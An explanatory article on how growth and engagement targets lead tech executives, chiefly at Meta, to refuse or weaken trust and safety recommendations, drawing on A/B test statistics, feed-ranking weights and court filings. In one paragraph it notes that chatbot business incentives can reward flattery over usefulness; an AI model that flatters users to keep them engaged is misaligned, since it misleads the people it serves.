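# When engagement targets override trust and safety teams inside technology companies

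## What do trust and safety teams do, and what counts as overriding them?

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for protecting people from harm that reaches them through a product: fraud, harassment, child sexual exploitation, encouragement to self-harm, or a chatbot's dangerous answers. A trust and safety team writes and enforces a product's rules on content and conduct and proposes protections for its users. Some companies call this work "integrity". *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the name to at least 1999, with eBay as an early user, and cites an industry estimate that more than 100,000 people worldwide do this work.

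The same companies employ growth teams, whose job is to raise the number of users and the time they spend on the product. Often the two groups want the same thing, since spam and abuse drive people away. But sometimes a protection would reduce the number of users or the time they spend, and somebody senior to both teams has to choose.

### What the teams do

*Key Functions and Roles*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists twelve functions. To see how the main ones fit together, suppose scammers begin posing as model scouts in an app's private messages. Threat researchers trace the accounts and work out how the scheme operates. Content policy staff write a rule against it. Engineers train software to spot likely offenders, and operations staff, many of them at outside contractors, judge the cases the software can't settle. Data scientists estimate how much still gets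 through. A product manager may then propose changing the app so that strangers can no longer message teenagers. Removing a scammer affects one bad account, but changing the app also affects ordinary users, so a growth team is much more likely to resist the change.

Detection systems can flag items that break no rule or miss items that do. *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a Stanford lecture by Facebook's former security chief (Stamos, 2026), explains the two standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. Raising one usually lowers the other, so a company that wants to catch nearly every predator will also lock out some innocent people. A leader who rejects a safeguard to avoid those wrongful lockouts is not necessarily pursuing growth.

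At AI developers, the work covers the model's behavior as well as that of its users. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes red teams, who attack a model before release to find out what it will do wrong. Many companies also employ AI ethics staff, and the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) suggest that the mandates of these staff often overlap with those of trust and safety teams. A review is a launch gate if a product or model must pass it before release, and only advisory if the product's managers may ignore the result.

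### Who makes the final decision

Companies have no standard way of organizing trust and safety teams, and they tend to set them up in a hurry. In *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write that these teams are "most often born in a crisis", and quote an early member of Zoom's team who had nobody to cover a holiday in the spring of 2020. In a larger company, the work usually spreads across several chains of command. The people who write the rules may answer to the legal or public policy department, reviewers to operations, and engineers to the managers of the product they are trying to make safer.

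Under most of these arrangements, safety staff make recommendations and someone else decides, typically the head of the product or, when departments disagree, the chief executive. TSPA describes content policy staff as briefing senior leaders and providing "recommendations and support for decisions". *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews with 47 trust and safety professionals, most of them current or former managers and directors. They described having heavy responsibility but limited autonomy, and said colleagues often regarded them as a cost centre or as people who block launches.

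A trust and safety manager's authority generally comes from the company, which can withdraw it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, Mark Zuckerberg has the final say. He is the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, and he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. For health software in England, by contrast, NHS England requires both the maker and the organisation that deploys a system to name a Clinical Safety Officer, as *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes. This officer is a senior registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documentation.

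### How engagement becomes revenue

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by visits, time spent, messages, clicks and return rate. Daily and monthly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a given day or month. Time spent is usually an average per user per day. Retention is the share of users who still come back after a set interval, such as thirty days after signing up.

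These numbers don't always move together. Someone who opens WhatsApp once counts as one daily user for Meta, and so does someone who scrolls Instagram for hours. Time spent can even rise while retention falls. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, staff reported that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete the app. The presentation surfaced in litigation, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted it in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

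Companies run A/B tests to learn how a change affects these numbers. They randomly assign users to two groups, give each group a different version of the product, and compare the groups' behaviour. If both groups are large and the one with a bedtime reminder spends 3% less time in the app, the reminder almost certainly caused the drop, because the company chose at random who got it.

Marketers pay Meta each time it shows an ad or each time a user takes an action, such as clicking, and the more time people spend in a feed, the more ads Meta can show them. Revenue is therefore roughly the number of ads shown times the average price. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price, which together match the 33% rise in revenue, to $56.3 billion. By the same calculation, a safeguard that cut the number of ads shown by 1%, with prices unchanged,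 would reduce revenue by about $560 million a quarter. The true loss could well be smaller, since scarcer ads may fetch more and Meta can vary how many it shows, but anyone proposing such a safeguard has to justify a potential loss on that scale.

Meta tells investors that the size and engagement of its user base are critical to its success, and that tougher enforcement against ads that break its rules lowers its revenue. It also warns that engagement may fall if users feel that its security and integrity work has made their experience worse. This warning is weaker evidence than the statement about ads, because companies list many possible risks, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The same list includes losing users over worries about safety and well-being, so Meta does not treat protecting users as purely harmful to its business. Meta (2026) listed daily active people,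 at 3.60 billion, first among the operating highlights in its second-quarter results.

Chatbot companies face a similar pressure to increase engagement, though often for different financial reasons. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by chatting for another hour, and the company has to pay for the computing power. The company needs that subscriber to renew, and free users to like the product enough to start paying. This rewards whatever brings people back, which can be usefulness or flattery. If a chatbot shows ads, more time spent using it can bring in more revenue, as on social media. Companies that spend far more than they earn also have to persuade investors that their audience will keep growing. Even profitable companies publicize their user numbers. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts in October that more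 than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, an AI agent then about two months old. That figure does not measure how many of them came back.

### Four kinds of override

An override is a decision by someone with authority over a product to refuse, weaken, delay or remove a safeguard that safety staff recommended. It can take four forms, illustrated below with invented examples.

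- Refusing a proposed safeguard. Safety staff at a photo app want to hide teenagers' accounts from strangers. An A/B test finds that new friendships fall by 4%, and the head of product turns the idea down.
- Loosening an existing rule. A live-streaming app makes newcomers wait a day before they can broadcast, which gives reviewers time to check them. The company wants more streamers and, over the reviewers' objections, cuts the wait to ten minutes.
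- Launching despite a warning. Reviewers at a dating app report that a new map feature lets users work out where a match lives. The marketing campaign already has a date, and the feature goes out on it.
- Denying a team the staff it needs. An app takes off in Brazil and the safety team asks for Portuguese-speaking reviewers. The finance director spends the money on winning more Brazilian users.

Understaffing is the hardest of these to prove. A refused proposal or an ignored warning usually leaves a dated message with a name on it, but an inadequate budget causes harm gradually, and it is hard to tell which harms an extra reviewer would have caught.

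Overriding a safety team can also be hard to distinguish from cutting costs. If a company lays off a tenth of its workforce, including a tenth of its safety team, it is saving money without having weighed a safeguard against growth, though users may end up just as exposed. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut its workforce in half and its trust and safety team by nearly a third, according to Blackwell's figures. Because the safety team was cut by a smaller share than the workforce as a whole, the layoffs alone are weak evidence about whether growth was the motive.

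A leader may also drop a rule because they believe it was wrong, whatever the effect on metrics. Meta cited free expression in January 2025 when it ended third-party fact-checking and scaled back automated detection, but Blackwell calls that reason a guise. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute from the change alone, because a sincere principle and a commercial interest could lead to the same decision. They need evidence of the reason, such as a message that cites the expected loss of users or a test result that someone attached to the refusal.

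### How much each kind of evidence can prove

Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from lawsuits, and a sentence in a court file may be anything from an established fact to a lawyer's claim.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company admission | That the company accepts a fact, often against its own interest | Anything beyond the exact words, which lawyers draft narrowly |
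| Court finding | A fact or a liability that binds the parties unless a higher court reverses it | Questions that the judge or jury did not have to answer |
| Internal document | What an employee wrote, and when | Whether the writer was right, and whether the person who decided agreed |
| Sworn testimony | What a named witness says under penalty of perjury | Whether poor memory or self-interest has bent the account |
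| Anonymous account | That someone with apparent inside knowledge describes a practice; many such accounts may reveal a pattern | Whether a particular decision happened as described |
| Plaintiff's allegation | What the plaintiff intends to prove | Whether it is true |

Several of these grades of evidence appear in the June 2026 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in a case that 29 state attorneys general brought against Meta. In an internal document, one employee wrote "IG is a drug", meaning Instagram, which establishes that employee's opinion. When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg in a deposition whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered "Yes". This sworn testimony has much of the force of an admission because it comes from the chief executive and cuts against his own company, but it concerns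 what Meta knew, not whether it refused any safeguard. The states allege that Meta built its platforms to be addictive and misled the public about it. Meta replies that social media addiction is not an established condition, and that the beliefs of some employees do not prove what its executives knew when they spoke in public.

The judge's order decided that a jury could reasonably side with the states, which is far short of finding that the states were right. Meta had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and on such a request the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Meta reached a settlement worth $18 billion with 48 states in August 2026, Veiga reports, but a settlement yields money and promises without a ruling on the disputed facts. A jury's verdict does count as a finding, though an appeal may overturn it.

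Anonymous accounts need the most care because they are often the most quotable. One of Blackwell's workshop participants, identified only as P3, said, "At Facebook, anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement." Nobody can question P3 about this claim, and it is too sweeping to take literally, since Meta itself tells investors that worries about safety can drive users away. But it is good evidence of how the conflict looked to someone close to it. Shulruff and Menking separately interviewed pseudonymous safety managers, who described similar friction. Their accounts make a general pattern more believable but do not prove that any particular override happened.

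### Why court documents are a selected sample

Lawsuits expose more of a company's files than almost anything else, but they do so unevenly. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, a large company may produce millions of pages. The plaintiffs' lawyers quote the sharpest sentences from the few pages that help them most, often with omissions. The defendant makes its own selection and withholds its lawyers' advice as privileged. Some of the remaining material stays under seal. In the Meta case, both sides filed numerous requests for secrecy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called many of them overbroad and refused to seal material cited in its order merely because a party considered it confidential, but it left other sealing disputes for later.

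Court files can prove that a particular override happened, but they cannot show how often leaders overrule their safety staff, because lawsuits are not a representative sample of these decisions. Lawyers sue companies that can pay, over injuries that a jury will understand, and mostly in the United States, where discovery is unusually broad. A start-up with the same habits may never be sued, and a case that settles early may put very little on the public record. No one sues over a safeguard that a company adopted without dispute. The exhibits might look the same whether a company refused ten of twelve safety proposals or ten of a thousand.

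## Why does growth usually win the argument inside a company?

The way companies test their products helps explain why leaders sometimes refuse safeguards. An A/B test can show within days how much a safeguard reduces engagement, but the benefit may be rare, slow to appear or go unmeasured. The person weighing the two is often responsible for engagement and not for harm, so growth can win without anyone arguing that safety is unimportant.

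### How a test becomes a refusal

Suppose a messaging app's product team has six months to raise the share of users who come back each day. Safety staff propose a warning screen before anyone replies to a stranger, because scammers find their victims that way. In an A/B test, the daily return rate among people who see the warning slips from 60% to 59.7% within a week. Scams may have fallen, but so few users lose money in any one week that the count varies by chance, and some victims won't notice for a month. The head of product now has a firm estimate of how much the warning lowers the return rate, but only the safety team's reasoning that it prevents scams. Her own performance review will include the return rate. She asks the safety team to propose something that lowers it less.

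Tests that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks, while teams pursue their own goals over six to twelve months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 people, mostly from large platforms. The metrics for both launch tests and team goals include measures of content quality, so safety isn't always left out. But the volume of tests leaves little time to debate each one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a later workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed many of the documents discussed below, told senators, "The metrics make the decision.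 Unfortunately that itself is a decision," as quoted by Election Law Blog.

### Why rare harms are hard to detect

A rule of thumb gives the number of users that a test needs in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who return, or who suffer the harm, and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect. A test of this size will detect a real change of size d about 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

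For the return rate, p is 0.6 and d is 0.003, so the test needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.003², or about 427,000 users per group. If the scam hits 1 user in 10,000 and the warning prevents a fifth of cases, p is 0.0001, d is 0.00002, and the test needs about 4 million users per group. Detecting that fall in scams therefore takes more than nine times as many users as detecting the loss of one daily user in 200.

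If the company runs only the smaller test, it should expect about 43 victims in the ordinary group and 34 in the group that sees the warning. Chance alone commonly moves that gap by nine in either direction, so the test would detect the improvement only about one time in six. If only one in ten victims reports the scam, reports come from just 1 user in 100,000, and the company needs 40 million people per group. Meta has enough users for that, but an app with 10 million users does not.

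This imbalance applies mainly to partial protection against rare harms. An experiment could detect a warning that stopped the scam completely with fewer than 200,000 users per group. Common harms are also easier to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a regular Meta survey that asked users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or impersonation in the past week. One platform at the workshop had found it possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but very difficult to raise general well-being. Companies can also measure the effect of an existing safeguard by withholding it. Meta temporarily takes no action on a small part of the content that breaks its rules to learn what its enforcement achieves.

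Even perfect measurement wouldn't be enough to make the decision, because the formula doesn't include how severe the harm is. A company might sensibly give up thousands of daily visits to prevent one case of blackmail. An A/B test can't determine how many visits to give up to prevent a given harm, so someone has to decide.

### How engagement ranking works

The same preference for measurable use is built into the feed itself. Software has to choose a few posts for each user from a large pool. For every candidate post, it predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

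score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Each post's score is a weighted sum, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Cunningham and colleagues say this sum is typically the core of a ranking system, and that companies often add hundreds of other terms to it, including penalties for spam or clickbait.

Companies rank feeds for engagement because it keeps people on them longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A Facebook employee who gave a 2018 internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" answered "Probably" and wrote that even asking "feels slightly blasphemous", according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

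### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but benefit more from it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, cites internal memos that gave another reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

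Facebook gave a like one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. Hagey and Horwitz give the same weights as Metz does in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on the internal notes, but they put a reply to an event invitation at 30 points and Metz puts it at 15. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

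Some invented probabilities illustrate the effect of these weights. Suppose a friend posts a holiday photo, and you have a 20% chance of liking it, a 2% chance of adding a reaction emoji and a 0.5% chance of writing a substantial comment. It scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45. Another friend posts a furious attack on immigrants. Your chances are 5%, 4% and 3%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15 and ranks above the photo, although you are four times as likely to like the photo. Had a stranger written the attack, the 0.3 multiplier would have cut its score to about 0.35, and the photo would have ranked higher. But Facebook also gave posts credit for "downstream MSI", the comments and shares it expected as a post passed along a chain of reshares. A post could rise in your feed because of what Facebook expected other people to do after you shared it.

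In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the most divisive material was going viral. Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, two researchers reported that one Polish political party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the new algorithm.

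These memos are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and told each other, but weaker evidence of what the change did to politics. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own tone. Facebook also failed to find the benefit it had promised. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 company survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

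The change did better for the business. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. They say time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note that Metz describes, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds.

The integrity team proposed removing the downstream MSI boost. Early tests on civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these fixes, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She told colleagues in writing that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that condition, a material loss of MSI was enough to block the change, however much it reduced the spread of false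 content.

The memo is Stepanov's account of the meeting, not Zuckerberg's words, and it describes a conditional refusal. Haugen went further in sworn testimony, telling senators that Zuckerberg chose not to remove downstream MSI even if only in at-risk countries, according to The Independent. But Hagey and Horwitz found that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

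Facebook denied that its ranking had caused the world's divisions, and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said people will exploit any system of this kind, and that the integrity team exists to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its head of policy, Monika Bickert, told the Associated Press, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that the company also said it had spent $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working on safety. Spending on that scale doesn't explain why this particular fix had to leave MSI unharmed.

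### What controlled studies of ranking have found

Outside researchers have since tested what engagement ranking favours. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's feed with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in shuffled order.

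Readers judged the people whose tweets the algorithm chose to be angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 each. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. So the algorithm did not simply give people what they said they wanted, at least in politics.

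But asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Newer studies have reached similar findings about content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used a controlled experiment to show that ranking for engagement and personalizing the results together push audiences apart. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, and traced the mismatch between the feeds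 and users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

Showing that ranking changes people's attitudes is harder. The 2020 experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on polarization. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%, because the ordinary ranking system filtered for quality as well as predicting engagement. Switching off the algorithm would also have reduced the time users spent on Facebook by a fifth.

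Replacing the algorithm has given better results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, content that appeals across party lines, or reliable news. A browser extension altered what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. That change is small, but the researchers estimate that the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

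The alternatives reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. These figures pool all five alternatives and cover only desktop browsers, so they are a rough guide to what would happen if a company changed its own app. Still, a manager at Facebook would have seen a decline, while a manager at X could have presented the results as growth.

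### Bonuses, reporting lines and rivals

When pay depends on engagement, even a small loss of it can matter to the people who decide. Haugen testified to senators that hurting MSI would cost "a bunch of people" their bonuses. Zuckerberg has disputed such descriptions of how the company rewards staff, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*. Even without greed, an engineer who has spent six months raising a metric will want strong evidence before accepting a change that lowers it.

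Reporting lines put the burden of proof on the safety team. At Facebook, the people who ran the feed set the weights, and the integrity team had to find the damage and propose exceptions. Sometimes the weights made its safeguards ineffective. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that in 2019 a data scientist discovered post scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. If a harmful post scored a billion, a safeguard that halved its score would still leave it at the top of the feed with 500 million.

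Other departments could also object to safeguards, for political reasons rather than for the sake of growth. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo, describes the communications and public policy teams as routinely giving advice on enforcement, new rules and the design of algorithms, and often blocking changes that could harm powerful politicians.

Competition can push a company towards the same choice even if its leaders would prefer a safer product. Suppose two companies with rival apps, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard that slightly reduces use. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars.

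| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| **A drops it** | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. If B keeps it, A earns $12 million by dropping it instead of $10 million by keeping it, and if B drops it, A earns $8 million instead of $7 million. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had kept it. Neither can fix this alone, but a $3 million fine for dropping the safeguard would, because dropping it would then be less profitable than keeping it. A would earn $9 million instead of $10 million if B kept it, and $5 million instead of $7 million if B dropped it.

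Facebook had reason to worry about rivals. Its documents from 2020 showed young adults using it far less than older people did, and the company acknowledged "tough competition" from TikTok and Snapchat, Ortutay reports. But the table describes a trap only if dropping the safeguard attracts users. If people tire of an app without the safeguard and leave, A might earn 9 by dropping the safeguard when its rival keeps it, and 6 when its rival drops it too. Keeping the safeguard would then be the better choice in both cases, even without a fine.

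### When a safer product gained users

Several long experiments suggest that a change's effect on engagement can reverse over time. Facebook once tried sending people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than among people who got the usual number, Sigerson and colleagues report. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook also tested the opposite kind of change, removing several quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from some users' feeds. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

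Other safeguards did not reduce engagement. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram used a new model to choose which notifications to send, and cut their number substantially with no decline in engagement. Facebook took longer to change the weight of its "angry" reaction, which from 2017 counted as much as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Managers shelved proposals to reduce its weight, and a staff member later explained that at least once this was because they were reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others. Merrill and Oremus report that after Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020, users were just as active as before, and the company's data scientists found that they saw less misinformation and graphic violence.

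These cases don't show that safety usually benefits the company. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that long-term results rarely reverse short-term ones completely, and that the public literature exaggerates such reversals because they make good stories. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of them. But reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality, where many safeguards belong. An effect can also grow or shrink without changing direction. On social media, a new ranking takes about a month to have even half of its eventual effect on daily users, so a two-week test may understate the lasting loss of users from a safeguard as easily as it misses a lasting gain.

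Nobody knows how many rejected safeguards would have helped the company in the long run, partly because companies, as Sigerson and colleagues note, tend to stop a test early when the results look bad. A safeguard with bad results in its second week is therefore unlikely to be tested for a year, as Facebook's notifications experiment was. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, but long tests are costly, and companies usually reserve them for their most significant changes.

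## What did Meta do when safety measures threatened growth?

School districts suing Meta have assembled the most detailed account of how one company made these choices. They filed their brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. The districts quote hundreds of emails, chats, presentations and depositions to persuade the judge that a jury should hear the case.

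The brief argues only the districts' side, and its account of what the quotations show is an allegation. The public could not read the exhibits when the districts filed the brief, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. He said the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that Meta had "made real changes to protect teens".

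### Private by default

When an account is private by default, strangers cannot see or freely contact it unless its owner changes the setting. In August 2018 Guy Rosen, Meta's security chief, emailed Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, about what happens without that protection. He described a stranger finding a girl's account, messaging her and starting a conversation, and wrote, "That is where all the bad stuff happens" (p. 54 of the brief).

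In autumn 2019 Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought younger users and newcomers should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended making every teenager's account private by default, and letting only connected accounts tag them, mention them or add them to group messages (p. 55). Meta asked its growth team what effect this would have. One reply read, "This will likely smash engagement, DAP, MAP etc," referring to daily and monthly active people.

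By the following spring, the growth team had estimated that a private-by-default setting would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year (p. 56). Another internal estimate was that it would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages (p. 57). If both were right, Instagram would have avoided about 1,300 unwanted interactions in a year for each teenager it lost. Some of those interactions would have been spam and others sexual approaches to children, so the ratio alone can't show whether the change was worth making.

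In April 2020 Meta told its well-being researchers, "We will not create any new default interaction settings for private accounts." Leaders also asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made" (p. 56). Two researchers then wrote a note defending the existing settings, arguing mainly that new users form good connections with people they don't know. That is a real benefit for, say, a teenage musician looking for an audience. But the researchers wrote the note after the decision, so it is poor evidence of why Meta made it.

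When Meta reconsidered the proposal in August 2020, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting a 2.2% loss of daily active teenagers over five years (p. 58). Meta did not launch it that year. The reason given in one internal document was that "the growth impact was too high", and another described the proposal as "scrapped due to growth concerns".

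Stone's complaint about cherry-picking is weak here. More context might soften a sarcastic chat message, but it is hard to imagine context that would turn five recommendations into one or change what those two documents mean. The passages don't identify who made the decision, which the districts attribute only to "leadership".

In March 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. That year it also made private accounts the default for new users under 16, but not for teenagers who already had accounts. The new users saw a screen offering both choices, with the private one already selected, rather than getting a private account automatically (pp. 58–59). In February 2022, staff declared a sitewide emergency after discovering that half of the message requests reaching teenagers still came from adults. The block had missed senders who gave no age,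 among others. Meta did not extend private accounts to all teenagers until the end of 2024, five years after its researcher had recommended it.

The districts exaggerate the harm caused by the delay. They multiply 5.4 million by 365 and conclude that Meta allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors" (p. 58), but a page earlier they describe the 5.4 million only as unwanted interactions. They also assume that the setting would have worked perfectly from the first day, which the 2022 emergency makes doubtful. One employee complained that the 2021 version badly hurt teenage engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics" (p. 59). Meta may have given the protection to too few people to see an effect, but the complaint still supports the company's case.

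### Do the new protections work?

Meta mainly responds to criticism of its past decisions by saying that it has since made Instagram safer. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which combine private settings with limits on messages and content. Arturo Béjar, a former head of Facebook's user-protection team who later became a whistleblower, tested the accounts' safety tools for *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners.

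In March 2025, Béjar set up test accounts posing as a teenager and tried the tools himself. Fairplay explains that Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him in June and July to verify the results. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reports that 30 of the 47 tools were "substantially ineffective or no longer exist". Only 17%, or eight tools, worked as Meta described, according to Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025). The remaining nine fell between these two groups.

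Meta told the BBC that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts" and misstates how the tools work. It also said teenagers now see less harmful content. The people behind the test were not neutral. Béjar has testified against Meta, and bereaved parents who blame social media founded two of the groups involved, Daily Sabah reports. But Laura Edelson, a Northeastern professor, oversaw a review of the findings, so Meta needs to identify which tests went wrong to support its objection.

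The report's count covers features that Instagram announced over more than a decade, so it could include a tool as a failure even if Meta had replaced it with a better one. It also gives an obscure comment filter the same weight as the block on messages from adults. Meta could therefore be right that teenagers see less harmful content even if most of its tools fail.

Evidence on contact with strangers is also discouraging, though less rigorous. In a separate report described by TIME, nearly 60% of children who received unwanted messages in Teen Accounts said the messages came from people they believed were adults. Meta called the report "deeply subjective", and the children were guessing at the senders' ages. Other companies' tools may be little better. According to the Social Science Research Council, a later test across four platforms found that 51 of 86 child safety features were broken,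 missing or buried in settings.

### Hidden likes and cosmetic-surgery filters

Meta often kept a safeguard but made it optional. In 2019 Mosseri announced a test, codenamed Project Daisy, of hiding like counts on Instagram posts. Meta's researchers found that hiding them made users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves" (p. 49 of the brief). It also cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29% (p. 50). Meta shelved the change, then brought it back in 2021 as an option, which 0.72% of users switched on.

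Meta also made "Take a Break", which reminds people to stop after 20 minutes, optional rather than on by default. It did not let the team even test it as a default, because managers thought that withdrawing it afterwards would look bad (p. 44). Meta expected more than 99% of teenagers not to use the optional version. Only 0.45% of users adopted it (p. 45), so offering it as an option had nearly the same effect as not offering it.

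The case for Daisy was open to doubt. The quoted research does not include the size of the improvement, and Zuckerberg wrote that he was "unconvinced" a full launch would be positive. But a staff member called hiding likes "one of the clearest things" Meta could do for well-being, and doubted that any broad change could pass if this one failed (p. 50).

Zuckerberg himself made the decision on cosmetic-surgery filters, which reshape a user's face in a photo or video as a surgeon might. Meta temporarily banned the filters in October 2019 and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended prohibiting them, warning of harm to body image and mental health, particularly among young people (pp. 51–52).

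Meta lifted the ban in May 2020. Zuckerberg told product teams to let people create and share the filters but not to promote them in Instagram's effects gallery. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations and warned that people might "go elsewhere" if Meta restricted the filters. One senior executive wrote to Zuckerberg that they would support the decision but didn't think it was "the right call given the risks". One of the executive's two teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia, an obsessive distress about one's appearance (p. 52).

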